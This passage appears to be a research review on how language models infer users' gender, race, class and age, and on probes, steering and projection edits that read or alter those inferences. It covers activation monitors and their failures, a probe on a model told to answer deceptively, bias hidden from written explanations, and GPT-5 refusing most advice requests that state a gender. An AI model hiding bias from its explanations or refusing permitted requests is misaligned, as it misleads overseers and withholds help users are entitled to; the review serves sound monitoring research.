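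But the test has no text baseline, and a classifier that only counts words might also transfer from role-played users to Reddit, since a phrase such as "my wife" is a clue in both settings. Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) found in *Hidden Signals in Language* that simple classifiers could detect gender and age from the text of comments in the same Reddit collection. They trained these classifiers on Reddit rather than on role-played users, so their results can't replace the missing baseline. A probe that works on Reddit comments may still fail in chats, since *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that probes trained on explicit cues failed on natural conversations.

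LLaMa2Chat's completions of sentences such as "I think the gender of this user is" are better evidence that it can infer these attributes, because the test uses no trained classifier that could have learned the role-players' habits. The model named the assigned gender 86% of the time and the right socioeconomic status 77% of the time. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also traces a model's answers back to the neurons that contributed to them. A user shares a fact and asks for the summary box of an imaginary Wikipedia article about themselves, and the researchers trace the entries for gender or religion. Both methods make the model state an attribute, so neither shows what it infers during ordinary replies.

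### What a rise across layers can show

Chen and colleagues argued that their reading probes were unlikely to be just picking up the raw text, because the probes' accuracy generally rose from earlier to later layers.

The probe reads the last word of the appended sentence, "is", whose starting activation is identical for every user, so its accuracy has to begin at chance. The rise in later layers shows that the model moves information about the conversation to that word, but accuracy would rise even if those layers only copied over the fact that the word "husband" had occurred. A more demanding baseline averages the starting activations of all the words in the text. *Represented but misread* (2026), which probed models for information about a text's authorship, used this baseline alongside word counts and 14 statistics such as sentence length.

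Comparing layers by probe accuracy can also mislead, because a probe may score well by memorizing which label goes with which word. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the probes again. A probe can succeed at this *control task* only by memorizing the random labels, so a much higher score on the real task suggests that the probe isn't relying on memorization alone.

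On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the one with random labels. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so much more of its accuracy on the real task could come from memorization. On the second layer, the linear probe's score was slightly lower on the real task, at 96.6%, but it fell further on random labels, to 65.2%. The first layer's small lead may therefore reflect easier access to each word's identity rather than better information about grammar.

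*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone, after a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on such a task. Memorizing random labels can't explain TalkTuner's scores, though. The same words appear in training and test sentences, but TalkTuner's conversations contain no duplicates, so a random label memorized for one conversation doesn't help predict the label of another. TalkTuner's scores are still hard to interpret because certain words do predict a user's gender in new conversations.

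### Steering, and information the model doesn't use

Garg's results don't undermine TalkTuner's steering experiments, because a classifier that counts words can't change what a chatbot writes. Those experiments show that steering along the control probes' directions can affect answers, but they don't show that the model normally relies on those directions.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that editing an activation along a direction can change a model's output by activating a pathway that is normally dormant. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for women and −1 for men, but no later layer uses it. The second can change which clothes the model recommends, but it is 0 for everyone. The direction v = (0.71, 0.71) mixes the two. If a researcher takes a man's activation, (−1, 0), and gives it the value along v that a woman's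 activation has, the result is (0, 1). The recommendation changes because the edit has changed the second number, which never distinguished men from women before.

This worry may be smaller for TalkTuner. Makelov and colleagues argue that edits to the residual stream, which TalkTuner uses, are less prone to the problem. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) note in *Whose Effect Is It?* that some researchers also dispute Makelov and colleagues' account of dormant pathways. They studied directions that change a model's output more than copying over the entire activation does, and traced most of the excess to training that rewards larger effects. TalkTuner's control probes were trained only to predict labels, not to produce larger effects.

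Chen and colleagues chose the steering strength and layers by their results on trial questions, and they steered ten layers throughout each reply. This may have moved the activations beyond anything a real user would produce. To measure success, GPT-4 matched two answers to the opposite directions in which they had been steered, such as male and female. Guessing would therefore be right half the time, and the test did not use the unsteered answer. A useful check would be to copy the whole activation from a woman's conversation into a man's otherwise identical one. If steering changes the answer more than this copy does, the extra change is an artifact of the steering.

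A direction can also combine information that the model uses with information it ignores. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a truth probe on Gemma 2 9B, which they had told to answer factual questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into thousands of simpler features. They ranked these features once by alignment with the probe and once by influence on the model's answer. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings.

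Removing features that ranked high on both lists reversed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones. The contrast was weaker, at 12.2% against 8.5%, when the features were ranked on half of the statements and tested on the other half. Still, a monitor built on such a probe would respond partly to features that have little effect on what the model writes.

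### What activations have to add in a monitor

A company that only wants to know its users' gender gains little from activations if word counts work as well. Activations are useful for monitoring user models when the model's assumption differs from what the text indicates, such as when a chatbot represents a man as a woman although he has stated his gender. A text classifier trained on users' real gender should miss such cases, so a monitor should be tested on them. The text baseline should also be trained to predict the same target as the probe, which is the model's assumption or behaviour rather than the user's actual gender.

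*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) reports a related test on sycophancy. Four models judged whether the person telling an online anecdote was in the wrong, after the user had hinted at an answer. Monitors then had to predict whether the hint had changed the verdict. Monitors that used the activations behind the original verdict reached an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98. The researchers also trained monitors on the activations the model produced when given the same text in a different chat format or with an added instruction. The original activations raised the AUC by at most 0.014 over the best alternative.

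The advantage was often larger for anecdotes where a light paraphrase changed whether the hint mattered. In these cases, the content alone poorly predicts the model's behaviour. All of these monitors used the model's activations in some form, so the experiment doesn't show how well a classifier using only the text would have done.

Activation probes have clearly outperformed simple text features in some other tasks. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a probe trained on synthetic conversations did much better than a word-statistics classifier on other datasets. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) used probes to stop AI agents early when they were likely to fail, which saved 41.6% in one setting, while a monitor that used only outward behaviour saved 9.9%. In *Why2Speak*, probes outperformed word counts modestly before the model reasoned about its decision and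 substantially afterwards. The word counts covered only the input, so a classifier that also read the written reasoning might have narrowed the gap.

Probes also save compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) points out that they reuse activations the model has already computed, which avoids running a second language model over the text. But counting words takes even less compute, so this advantage favours a probe only where word counts aren't good enough.

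## Names, jobs and hobbies: inferences the user never stated

Garg's results suggest a better way to test whether a model infers things about its users. Researchers can train a probe on conversations in which users state who they are, then apply it to conversations in which they give only a name, a job or a hobby. A probe trained on statements like "I'm a woman" can't have learned from them that Connor is usually a man's name or that most nannies are women. If it still predicts gender from a name or job, the association must come from the language model.

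### From stated identity to names and jobs

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, ran this test on four open models: Magistral 24B (French), Qwen3 14B (Chinese), and GPT-OSS 20B and OLMo2-1B (both American). They wrote 2,500 dialogues in which users state their gender (male or female), race (Black or White) and class (rich or poor). Each dialogue also mentions someone with different attributes, as in "I'm a woman, I'm White, I'm poor, my neighbor is rich". A probe that only detected mentions of wealth would fail on this example, because the rich person isn't the user.

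On unseen dialogues, the probes reached an AUC above 0.98 for all three attributes in the three larger models and above 0.92 in OLMo. Near-perfect scores on templated text prove little by themselves, as Garg found with TalkTuner, and a classifier that counts word pairs could learn to detect "I'm poor". Bouchaud and Ramaciotti therefore tested the probes on harder messages. In some, the user only implied an attribute, for example by mentioning being a father. In another, a pregnant user described a poor Black man who gave up his seat for her. The probes still did well on these messages.

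The test with names is more informative. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used US census records to find first names common among men or women and surnames common among Black or White people, and put each name into 25 short introductions. On Magistral, the probes separated men's first names from women's with an AUC of 0.989 and the two groups of surnames with an AUC of 0.984.

An AUC this high shows that surnames shift the model's representation in the expected direction, but it doesn't measure how far. The probe may still have classified users with surnames from the Black list as White. For example, if every name on the White list scored 0.02 and every name on the Black list scored 0.05, the AUC would be a perfect 1, but the probe would classify everybody as White.

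Jobs gave similar results. For 50 occupations, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the gender reading after a user mentioned the job with the share of American workers in that job who are women. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order, was 0.87 for Qwen3, 0.82 for GPT-OSS and 0.79 for Magistral. Class readings matched hourly wages less closely, with correlations of 0.70 for GPT-OSS, 0.43 for Magistral and 0.40 for Qwen3.

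They also used 59 items, including skateboards, opera and steak, that 398 Americans had placed on scales of gender, race and class in an earlier survey. Where the survey showed a clear difference between two items, GPT-OSS's activations put them in the same order 80.3% of the time for gender and race, and 68.3% for class. Guessing would give 50%. The class results varied by type of item, from 88.9% for vehicles to 51.2% for clothes.

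OLMo's developers publish its training data, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could look there for the origin of these associations. They sampled passages about people doing particular jobs and sports and had GPT-5 label each person's gender. The share of women in the passages about each job or sport correlated with OLMo's gender readings, at 0.80 for jobs and 0.78 for sports. This is consistent with OLMo having learned the associations from its training data, but proving it would require training a model on different text.

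Steering along the probes' directions changed the models' guesses about the user, such as whether their parents came from France or Nigeria, or whether they lived in Manhattan or the South Bronx. Because the questions asked for guesses about the user, the results don't show whether steering along the same directions also affects ordinary advice.

### Career advice from GPT-5

To test ordinary advice, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti gave models 200 pairs of jobs, one stereotypically male and one stereotypically female, and asked which would suit the user. The only clue about the user was a line in the system prompt (the operator's instructions, which users don't normally see) that imitated a chatbot's memory and named a sport the user plays. GPT-5 chose the stereotypically male job 82.7% of the time when the probes linked the sport with men, and 62.5% of the time when they linked it with women.

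GPT-5 refused over 98% of requests for advice "as a man" or "as a woman" and asked for more context. An auditor who tests for bias by stating the user's gender would find almost nothing to measure, even though users whose stored memories mention a sport would still get different career advice.

OpenAI does not release GPT-5's weights, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could not examine its activations. GPT-5 may have inferred the user's gender from the sport and chosen a job to match. Or it may have learned a direct link between certain sports and certain jobs, without inferring the user's gender. On an open model, researchers could distinguish these explanations by projecting the gender direction out of the activations and repeating the question.

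On GPT-OSS, the figures were 68.1% and 61.8%, a much smaller difference with overlapping error margins, although Bouchaud and Ramaciotti say that the effect there matches that of an openly stated gender. Names did affect GPT-OSS's answers when users asked for a sport to try. It suggested dance and zumba about twice as often to users with women's names, and powerlifting and taekwondo more than twice as often to users with men's names.

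### When hobbies contradict the introduction

A user may also state one identity and then talk about things the model associates with another. Neplenbroek and colleagues built 14,000 conversations to separate these two kinds of cue, covering 13 groups defined by age, gender, race and socioeconomic status.

| What the user says at the start | What the user then talks about | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
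| Nothing about identity | Neutral topics | 250 |
| Nothing about identity | Topics typical of one group | 3,000 |
| A stated identity | Neutral topics | 3,250 |
| A stated identity | Topics typical of a different group | 7,500 |

Each conversation has an introduction and six rounds of questions, such as what else someone who loves miso soup might try. The researchers collected 404 stereotyped items, mostly from social science articles. They trained their probes only on the introductions and added a "no information" class for users who had said nothing about themselves. The probes reached 100% accuracy on these introductions, which is unsurprising because the sentences are so formulaic.

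They also used a measure that needs no probe. They checked which group's name the model gave the highest probability as the next word after "I think the gender of this user is". For stated identities, the table shows the percentage of conversations in which each measure ranked the stated group first after six rounds on neutral topics.

| Attribute | Gemma 2 9B: probe / likeliest word | Llama 3.1 8B: probe / likeliest word | OLMo 2 7B: probe / likeliest word |
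|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 87 / 89 | 99 / 92 | 67 / 87 |
| Gender | 94 / 69 | 94 / 77 | 44 / 90 |
| Race | 100 / 92 | 91 / 99 | 75 / 72 |
| Socioeconomic status | 100 / 100 | 99 / 100 | 92 / 100 |

Llama and Gemma mostly retain what users say about themselves. For OLMo, the measures give sharply different results on gender, so the probe alone does not show that OLMo lost that information. A model's answers are also an unreliable guide to what it has retained. When users asked Gemma directly for their race after six rounds, it answered correctly only 41% of the time, although the probe was right in nearly every case.

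Stereotyped topics shifted the probe's readings most for Gemma. The probe detected the stereotyped group more often than the stated one for non-binary users, and for users who stated another race but had typically Asian or Hispanic interests. In the cases that Neplenbroek and colleagues highlight, it classified users as the stereotyped group 56.4% to 74.2% of the time and as the stated group only 23.9% to 39.3% of the time. For example, it classified white users with typically Asian interests as Asian 68% of the time. Typically white interests had far less effect, and the probe still classified Asian users who had them as Asian 98.6% of the time.

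Llama was more resistant to stereotypes, with gender the main exception. The probe misread gender most often for women who talked about typically male interests. It classified white users with typically Asian interests as Asian even more often, 54.2% of the time, but it had already done so in 25.2% of their conversations on neutral topics. A fair measure of the stereotypes' effect has to subtract that starting rate.

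### Steering back to the stated identity

Neplenbroek and colleagues then tried to restore the stated identity by using the probe's weights to steer ten layers towards that group. They report that the stated group became the most likely word in more than 77% of conversations, and in every conversation for many groups. However, their full results include lower figures, such as 53% to 55% for non-binary users of Llama and about 69% for Hispanic users of Gemma with typically Asian or Black interests.

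The most likely next word is a weak test of steering, because the probe learned its direction at the end of the same unfinished sentence. Answers to other questions are better evidence. When men with typically female interests asked Gemma for advice or a piece of writing, steering raised the share of answers that mentioned only men from 46% to 81% and lowered the share that mentioned only women from 8.6% to zero. Part of that rise may have occurred because steering added men as a topic.

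Steering worked much less well for users who had not stated an identity. The researchers pushed the activations towards "no information" to try to remove the stereotyped assumption. The share of Llama's answers that mentioned the stereotyped group instead rose from 26% to 32% after typically Asian topics and from 34% to 42% after typically Hispanic ones. Gemma's mentions of the stereotyped gender fell by only 6 to 7 percentage points.

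One possible reason is that the "no information" examples were greetings such as "Hello, how are you doing?", so their direction may represent a greeting instead of the absence of an assumption. Adding that direction also leaves the stereotyped information in the activations, where later layers can still use it. Projecting out the directions for the groups would be a more direct test.

### An alarm that needs no outside labels

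A monitor usually can't check whether a model is right about its user. But when a user has said "I'm a man", the monitor can compare that statement with a probe's reading of the model's internal representation of him, and raise an alarm if they conflict. It would need a text classifier to find such statements, a probe that runs on later messages, and a threshold for how confident the probe must be that the user belongs to a different group before the alarm is raised.

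The table shows how often the probe assigned users the opposite gender to the one they had stated, which gives an idea of how often this would happen.

| Model and stated gender | Neutral topics | Topics typical of the opposite gender |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, women | 0.8% | 29.4% |
| Gemma, men | 0.2% | 41.4% |
| Llama, women | 0.4% | 38.6% |
| Llama, men | 1.4% | 28.6% |

An alarm for gender would therefore rarely fire on neutral topics, but an alarm for age would be much less useful. After conversations about things like bread and water, the probe on Gemma classified as children 27% of the users who had said they were adults and all of the users who had not mentioned their age. Gemma may actually represent these users as children, but the probe may also be unreliable on text unlike the introductions it was trained on.

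The alarm should also distinguish between failing to detect a user's stated identity and detecting one that contradicts it. After neutral conversations with OLMo, the probe classified only 9% of the women as women and 0.1% as men. An alarm that fired whenever the probe failed to detect the stated group would flag 91% of these women, although hardly any of the readings contradict what they stated.

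A contradiction doesn't prove the answer is bad, either. Gemma's probe classified 41% of men with typically female interests as women, but only 8.6% of Gemma's answers to them mentioned only women. For white users with typically Asian interests, the corresponding figures are 68% and 1.8%. The researchers counted explicit mentions of a group, so they would have missed subtler changes, such as a different choice of books or festivals. A system could check an alarm by steering the model towards the stated identity, generating the answer again and comparing the two versions. It might also rank alarms by the size of the internal shift, since *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger internal shifts go with larger changes in recommendations.

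Many users never state the attribute, and some statements are jokes or come from a character in a story. The alarm would also miss cases like GPT-5's career advice, where the user mentioned a sport but not their gender.

### How the user model changes over a conversation

The alarm works only if the probe measures the same thing at the latest message as it did at the introduction. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that their probes' performance declined only slightly over five or more turns after users had stated their attributes. But in OLMo, the probe recovered the stated gender in only 44% of conversations after six rounds, while the likeliest-word test recovered it in 90%. The model apparently still encoded the gender, but no longer along the direction that the probe had learned.

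Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence that directions can change their meaning in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They trained a probe to tell factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions, mainly using Gemma 3 27B. They then replayed a conversation in which a chatbot talks about chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. By the end, the probe classified factual answers to questions on that topic as non-factual, and vice versa. Its readings for basic science questions hardly changed.

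The reversal occurred even though the probe's training data included conversations in which the model gave deliberately opposite answers. Lampinen and colleagues also found that steering along one direction could have very different effects at different points in a conversation. They didn't study user attributes, but their results are a good reason to test a user-model probe on messages late in a conversation about the topics that might mislead it, since checks on unrelated topics could miss the problem.

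Memory features can make a mistaken inference last beyond the conversation. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about a user and asked for personalized writing and advice. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of the claims about the user went beyond what the facts supported. The tasks account for some of this, since describing a stranger's apartment requires inventing details. The rate was 59% for the most imaginative tasks, but still 27% for concrete ones such as choosing a gift.

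In a small pilot, Sun and colleagues had the 12 models update a written profile over eight rounds. Nine added inferred attributes at a steady rate, and the five that accumulated them fastest removed only 0.4% to 5% of earlier ones. The pilot used two invented users and told the models to preserve existing entries, so its results probably overstate the problem. But once a guess is in the profile, it becomes part of the text that a later conversation starts with, and a system that relies on the profile could treat it as something the user said.

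### Different cues for the same person

These experiments rely heavily on templates and American stereotypes. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's categories are all binary, while Neplenbroek and colleagues included non-binary users but found no stereotyped topics for them. Real conversations also contain fewer cues for probes to detect. In Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, probes on real conversations did better than guessing but still scored poorly, and the topic predicted a model's advice better than the user's group did.

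The choice of cue matters too. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) conveyed the same age, gender or race to seven models in six ways. Four used a name or an explicit statement, placed in the system prompt or the user's message. The other two used conversation histories, written by people or by language models. The models then answered 1,666 questions, including requests for medical advice, salary figures and moral judgements.

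Answers under different cues were very similar, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.96, probably in part because the questions differ far more than the users do. A senior engineer should ask for a higher salary than a junior clerk, however the model learns the person's gender. Different cues can still lead to different conclusions about bias, because those conclusions depend on small differences between groups.

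Weeber and colleagues looked for such differences in 24 combinations of task and attribute. Names in the system prompt produced statistically significant differences in only one combination, explicit statements in the user's message in 20, and real conversation histories in nine. Only two of those nine showed exactly the same differences under any other cue. On the moral judgements, the difference between Black and White users tended to reverse direction between conversation histories and explicit statements.

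Weeber and colleagues conclude that models do not appear to connect a user's name or history with their internal representation of a stated identity. They did not examine the models' activations, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's results count against this explanation for names, because probes trained on stated identities generalized to names in all four models. The two findings are compatible if names change the representation only slightly, or if the models make little use of it when answering most of the questions.

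Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, provide some support for a slight shift. They asked models to infer the user's race from different cues. When the prompt stated that the user was Black, GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.1 8B answered "Black" about 99% of the time. With names typical of Black Americans, GPT-5.2 gave that answer 9% to 36% of the time, depending on the list of names, and Llama 5% to 11%. With real conversation histories, the figure was below 2%.

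They also found that answers were often more closely linked to the race the model inferred than to the race the cue was meant to convey. GPT-5.2 recommended salaries about $1,240 higher for users it inferred to be Black than for users it inferred to be White. The intended race made a difference of only about $240, which was not statistically significant. GPT-5.2's medical and legal answers showed no such link.

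Dialect is a hard case for a monitor of user models. OLMo 2 7B never guessed "Black" when users wrote in African American Vernacular English, yet its advice changed more with dialect than the other two models' advice did. Tonneau and colleagues relied on the model's stated guess, so a probe might still have found a racial inference. If there was none, the wording changed the advice directly, and a monitor that tracked only the representation of race would have missed the effect.

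## Does the internal signal track how much the answer changes?

A large shift in a model's activations would be a useful warning if it reliably came with a large change in the answer. Yan, Wu and Le tested this in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (August 2026). They compared each conversation that contained demographic cues with a copy that lacked them, rather than training a probe to recognise groups. For each pair, they measured how much the model's activations differed and how much its film recommendations differed.

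GPT-4o wrote the conversations, which come in pairs. In one version, the user hints at a demographic group once in each of five turns, for example by mentioning a Kwanzaa celebration or a playground game, but never names the group. The neutral version keeps the assistant's topics but replaces these cues with filler. Both versions end with the same request for five films. The researchers ran 50 pairs for each of nine conditions (Black, Asian, White, male, female, child, adolescent, adult and older adult) on five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

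They measured the change in the films in two ways. *Plot distance* is how much the plot summaries of the two lists differ, whether or not the difference follows a stereotype. The *tagged share* is the fraction of the five films that GPT-4o associates with the cued group, minus the same fraction for the neutral list. One of the researchers relabelled 90 films without seeing GPT-4o's labels. The researcher's labels matched GPT-4o's for 93% of the race labels and 83% of the gender labels but only 63% of the age labels, so the age results are less reliable.

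### Choosing the layers by activation patching

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another to find out which of them affect the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". A researcher saves an activation from the Louvre prompt, then runs the Colosseum prompt and overwrites the matching activation with the saved one. If the model now favours "Paris" over "Rome", that activation carries enough information about the landmark to change the answer.

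Yan and colleagues copied the activation at the last token of the film request from the cued run into the neutral run, one layer at a time. They scored each layer by how much closer this brought the neutral run's next-token probabilities to those of the cued run:

score = 1 − D(patched, cued) / D(neutral, cued)

D measures how different two sets of probabilities are. If patching a layer reduces D from 0.20 to 0.05, the layer scores 0.75. For each model and condition, the researchers kept the ten layers with the highest average scores.

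A high score means the copied activation is sufficient to produce the change, but the model might also produce it in another way. The next token is also only the start of the first film's title. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) warns that different metrics can lead to different conclusions, though here two other measures of D gave seven to nine of the same ten layers.

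### The signal, and how well it predicts

The signal s is the length of the difference between the cued and neutral activations, divided by the length of the activation for the film request alone:

s = ‖A(cued) − A(neutral)‖ / ‖A(query)‖

Suppose an activation has two numbers, with A(query) = (6, 8), A(neutral) = (4, 5) and A(cued) = (7, 9). The difference between the cued and neutral activations is (3, 4), which has length 5, and A(query) has length 10, so s = 0.5. Dividing by the length of A(query) lets the researchers average s across layers whose activations differ in size. A difference of (−3, −4) would also give 0.5, so s measures how far the cues moved the activation but not which group they moved it towards.

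The table compares s with the change in films for three of the nine conditions. Each correlation is calculated across the 50 conversations in a condition, and each range covers the five models.

| Cues | Models whose recommendations shifted | Correlation with plot distance | Correlation with tagged share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | All five | 0.49 to 0.82 | 0.72 to 0.85 |
| Child | All five | 0.39 to 0.71 | 0.48 to 0.80 |
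| White | None | At most 0.34 | 0.18 in the only model with enough variation |

The highest correlation was 0.87, for Asian cues on Llama 3 8B, where s accounts for about three quarters of the variation in plot distance. A correlation of 0.39 accounts for only 15%. Llama also recommended books and articles after the same conversations, and the results were mixed. For female cues, the correlation with the tagged share was 0.66 for films, 0.17 for books and slightly negative for articles.

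Correlations were generally stronger where recommendations changed more, partly because there is little to predict when the lists hardly change. The weak correlations for White cues therefore don't show that s stayed small, which a monitor would need to avoid false alarms.

An internal difference can exist without affecting the answer. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) had Gemma 3 12B decide 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typical of Black or White Americans. The model approved 27.13% of applications with Black names and 27.27% of those with White names, although the difference between the two groups' activations grew through most of the network. Adding 40 times the average difference at certain middle layers turned almost all of 32 approvals for applicants with White names into denials, while a change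 in the opposite direction altered few decisions. The model could therefore use the information, but the difference at its natural size had no measurable effect on approvals.

*Fair on the Surface?* (Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) found a much weaker link, even in recommendations. The study gave six open models a user's history of films, books or games and changed only one sentence, for example from "The user is a woman" to "The user is a man". Averaged across models, the correlation between the internal shift and the change in the recommended list was 0.04 to 0.22, depending on the attribute and the type of item. Unlike the work that found a stronger link, this study stated the identity outright, read four fixed layers instead of choosing layers by patching, and compared titles instead of plots. Swapping one thriller for a similar one changes the title comparison but hardly affects plot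 distance. Any of these differences might explain the disagreement, but nobody has varied them one at a time.

### Identity or topic

A user who mentions Kwanzaa gives the model both a clue about their race and a topic, and either could explain why it recommends films about Black families. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the two. They claim only that the cue changes the activations and that the activations change which films the model recommends. Both could be true even if the model doesn't infer who the user is.

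Neplenbroek and colleagues give good reason to think that the topic of a real chat affects the advice a model gives. They added requests for advice to the end of thousands of recorded conversations, and the recommended salary varied by up to $20,000 between conversations. The largest significant difference between demographic groups was $571. Recommendations were higher after talk of luxury travel and lower after talk of a job search. A signal like s might well respond to a conversation about luxury travel, but the evidence doesn't show that this would be an inference about the user's class.

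### Two kinds of cue at once

Yan and colleagues also wrote four-turn conversations with two cues for each of two attributes, such as race and gender. For comparison, they replaced one attribute's cues with neutral filler. If the internal effects simply add, the difference vector for both attributes should equal the sum of the separate ones. They fitted

v(both) ≈ a·v(race) + b·v(gender)

and on Llama the average weights were a = 0.84 and b = 0.80, a little below the 1 and 1 of exact addition. Across all models and pairs of attributes, the two vectors together reconstructed 65% of the combined vector on average, measured by length, compared with 44% for the better of the two alone. Vectors from a different conversation with the same kinds of cue reconstructed less than 10%.

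The recommendations did not add up in the same way. In the three models tested, the plot distance for both attributes together was 28% to 38% below the sum of the distances for each alone. A list of five films has limited room for two sets of associations. On Llama, Black cues combined with female cues raised the share of films tagged for race by 22 percentage points, but combined with male cues they raised it by less than one. Only 12 of 405 such interactions were significant after correction for multiple tests.

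The contrast between the activations and the films is less clear than it looks, because the researchers added vectors in one case and distances in the other. If race cues shift an activation by (3, 0) and gender cues by (0, 4), the vectors add exactly to (3, 4), whose length of 5 is 29% less than 3 + 4. The signal s would therefore also fall short of the sum. Any rewording may also swap a film or two, and adding two plot distances counts this ordinary variation twice. Yan and colleagues accept that the internal and external measures aren't directly comparable.

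### Projecting out against asking

To try to undo the shift, the researchers averaged the difference vectors for each attribute into one direction v and removed the part it shared with the other attribute's direction. They then edited two to six layers in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B:

h' = h − α(h·v)v

Setting α = 1 projects out the component along v. They also tried values up to 5. Values above 1 reverse the sign of h·v, so if h·v is 2.2, an α of 5 changes it to −8.8. The alternative was an instruction to ignore the attribute.

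Each of the 18 settings had cues for two attributes and an edit aimed at one of them. By plot distance, the edit moved recommendations away from those for the targeted cues alone in 15 settings, and did at least as well as the instruction in 16. But recommendations can move away from the targeted-cue recommendations without moving towards the neutral ones. At α = 5, even random edits of the same size changed the plots.

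The tagged share is a better test. The table gives its changes in percentage points for six of the settings, so a fall of 20 points would mean one fewer tagged film in a list of five.

| Model and cues | Attribute targeted | Edit: targeted attribute | Edit: other attribute | Instruction: targeted attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, race and gender | Gender | −16.9 | +0.4 | +2.2 |
| Mistral, gender and age | Gender | −3.9 | −0.3 | +5.3 |
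| Llama, race and gender | Race | −3.0 | +0.2 | +2.5 |
| Llama, race and gender | Gender | +1.4 | −0.2 | −7.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, race and age | Race | −13.0 | −10.4 | −4.9 |
| Qwen3 8B, gender and age | Gender | −3.0 | −12.8 | +0.7 |

Asking Mistral to ignore gender made it recommend more films tagged for gender. On Llama, the instruction worked better than the edit in four of six settings. The comparison is also biased towards the edit, because the researchers report the edit at whichever strength reduced the targeted share most.

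The edit significantly reduced the targeted share in seven of the 18 settings, and in three of those it did not disturb the other attribute. On Qwen3 8B, editing out gender reduced films tagged for age more than four times as much as films tagged for gender. Someone who wanted to remove gender stereotypes but keep recommendations suitable for a child could not rely on this edit.

General ability declined little. On 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, accuracy fell by at most 0.6 percentage points at α = 1 and 2.8 at α = 5. The film lists changed much more. Their overlap with the unedited lists was 0.76 to 0.89 at α = 1 but only 0.39 to 0.59 at α = 5, so a model's answers can change considerably even when its benchmark score drops only slightly.

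Lu and colleagues tested directly whether such an edit made the lists for a man and a woman with the same history more similar, and found that it did not. On Qwen3 32B, projecting out gender reduced the internal difference almost eightfold, but the difference between the film lists rose from 0.36 to 0.76, where 0 means identical. A monitor that checked only the activations would have reported an improvement.

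### Better results in hiring

The same general approach worked more reliably in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025), where models screened job candidates under instructions not to discriminate. The instructions worked in simple tests but failed once the prompt included realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), an audit of 14 models, found smaller racial gaps in models from 2024 onwards, with none above about three points.

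Karvonen and Marks moved each activation to a neutral midpoint instead of to zero:

h' = h − (h·v − m)v

Here m is halfway between the two groups' average values of h·v. If the averages are 1 for men and 5 for women, every candidate gets 3. Setting the value to zero instead would move everyone outside the normal range, and doing so severely impaired Gemma 3 in early trials. The midpoint edit reduced the gaps to under 2.5 points in every test, and typically to under one, but lowered MMLU scores by 0.1 to 3.7 points. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, although the researchers had derived the directions from a separate synthetic dataset.

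They edited every layer and every token, whereas Yan and colleagues edited a few layers. A yes-or-no decision also leaves less room for side effects than a list of films. These results support the editing method, but the model was judging a candidate described in a document, not its user, so its user model may not have been involved at all.

Reading the models' written explanations would not have revealed the bias, because the explanations never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 résumés where changing the demographic signal reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision.

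### The missing neutral conversation

A live chat has no neutral copy, so a monitor can't compute s. An average direction from earlier conversations is a poor substitute because the difference vectors vary so much between conversations.

Another model could write the neutral copy. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes an audit in which a model rewrites a conversation without names, status cues or stated opinions, and a fresh model then answers it. But the rewriting model has to distinguish relevant details from irrelevant ones, and a user's age may be irrelevant to a question about tax software but essential to one about medication. Once the neutral copy exists, the system can also answer both versions and compare the answers directly. Using the internal signal instead would save some computation, but it would measure the change in the answer less directly.

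Oldfield and colleagues avoided the problem in their sycophancy test. They used matched pairs, with and without the user's hint, to label the training data, so the monitor needs only the actual conversation when in use. However, their models chose between two fixed answers, and a model's relative confidence in those answers was enough to predict the effect of the hint with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.96. A list of films or a page of advice has no such simple measure, and nobody has yet shown that the method works for demographic cues.

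## A decoder that answers questions about what the model believes of its user

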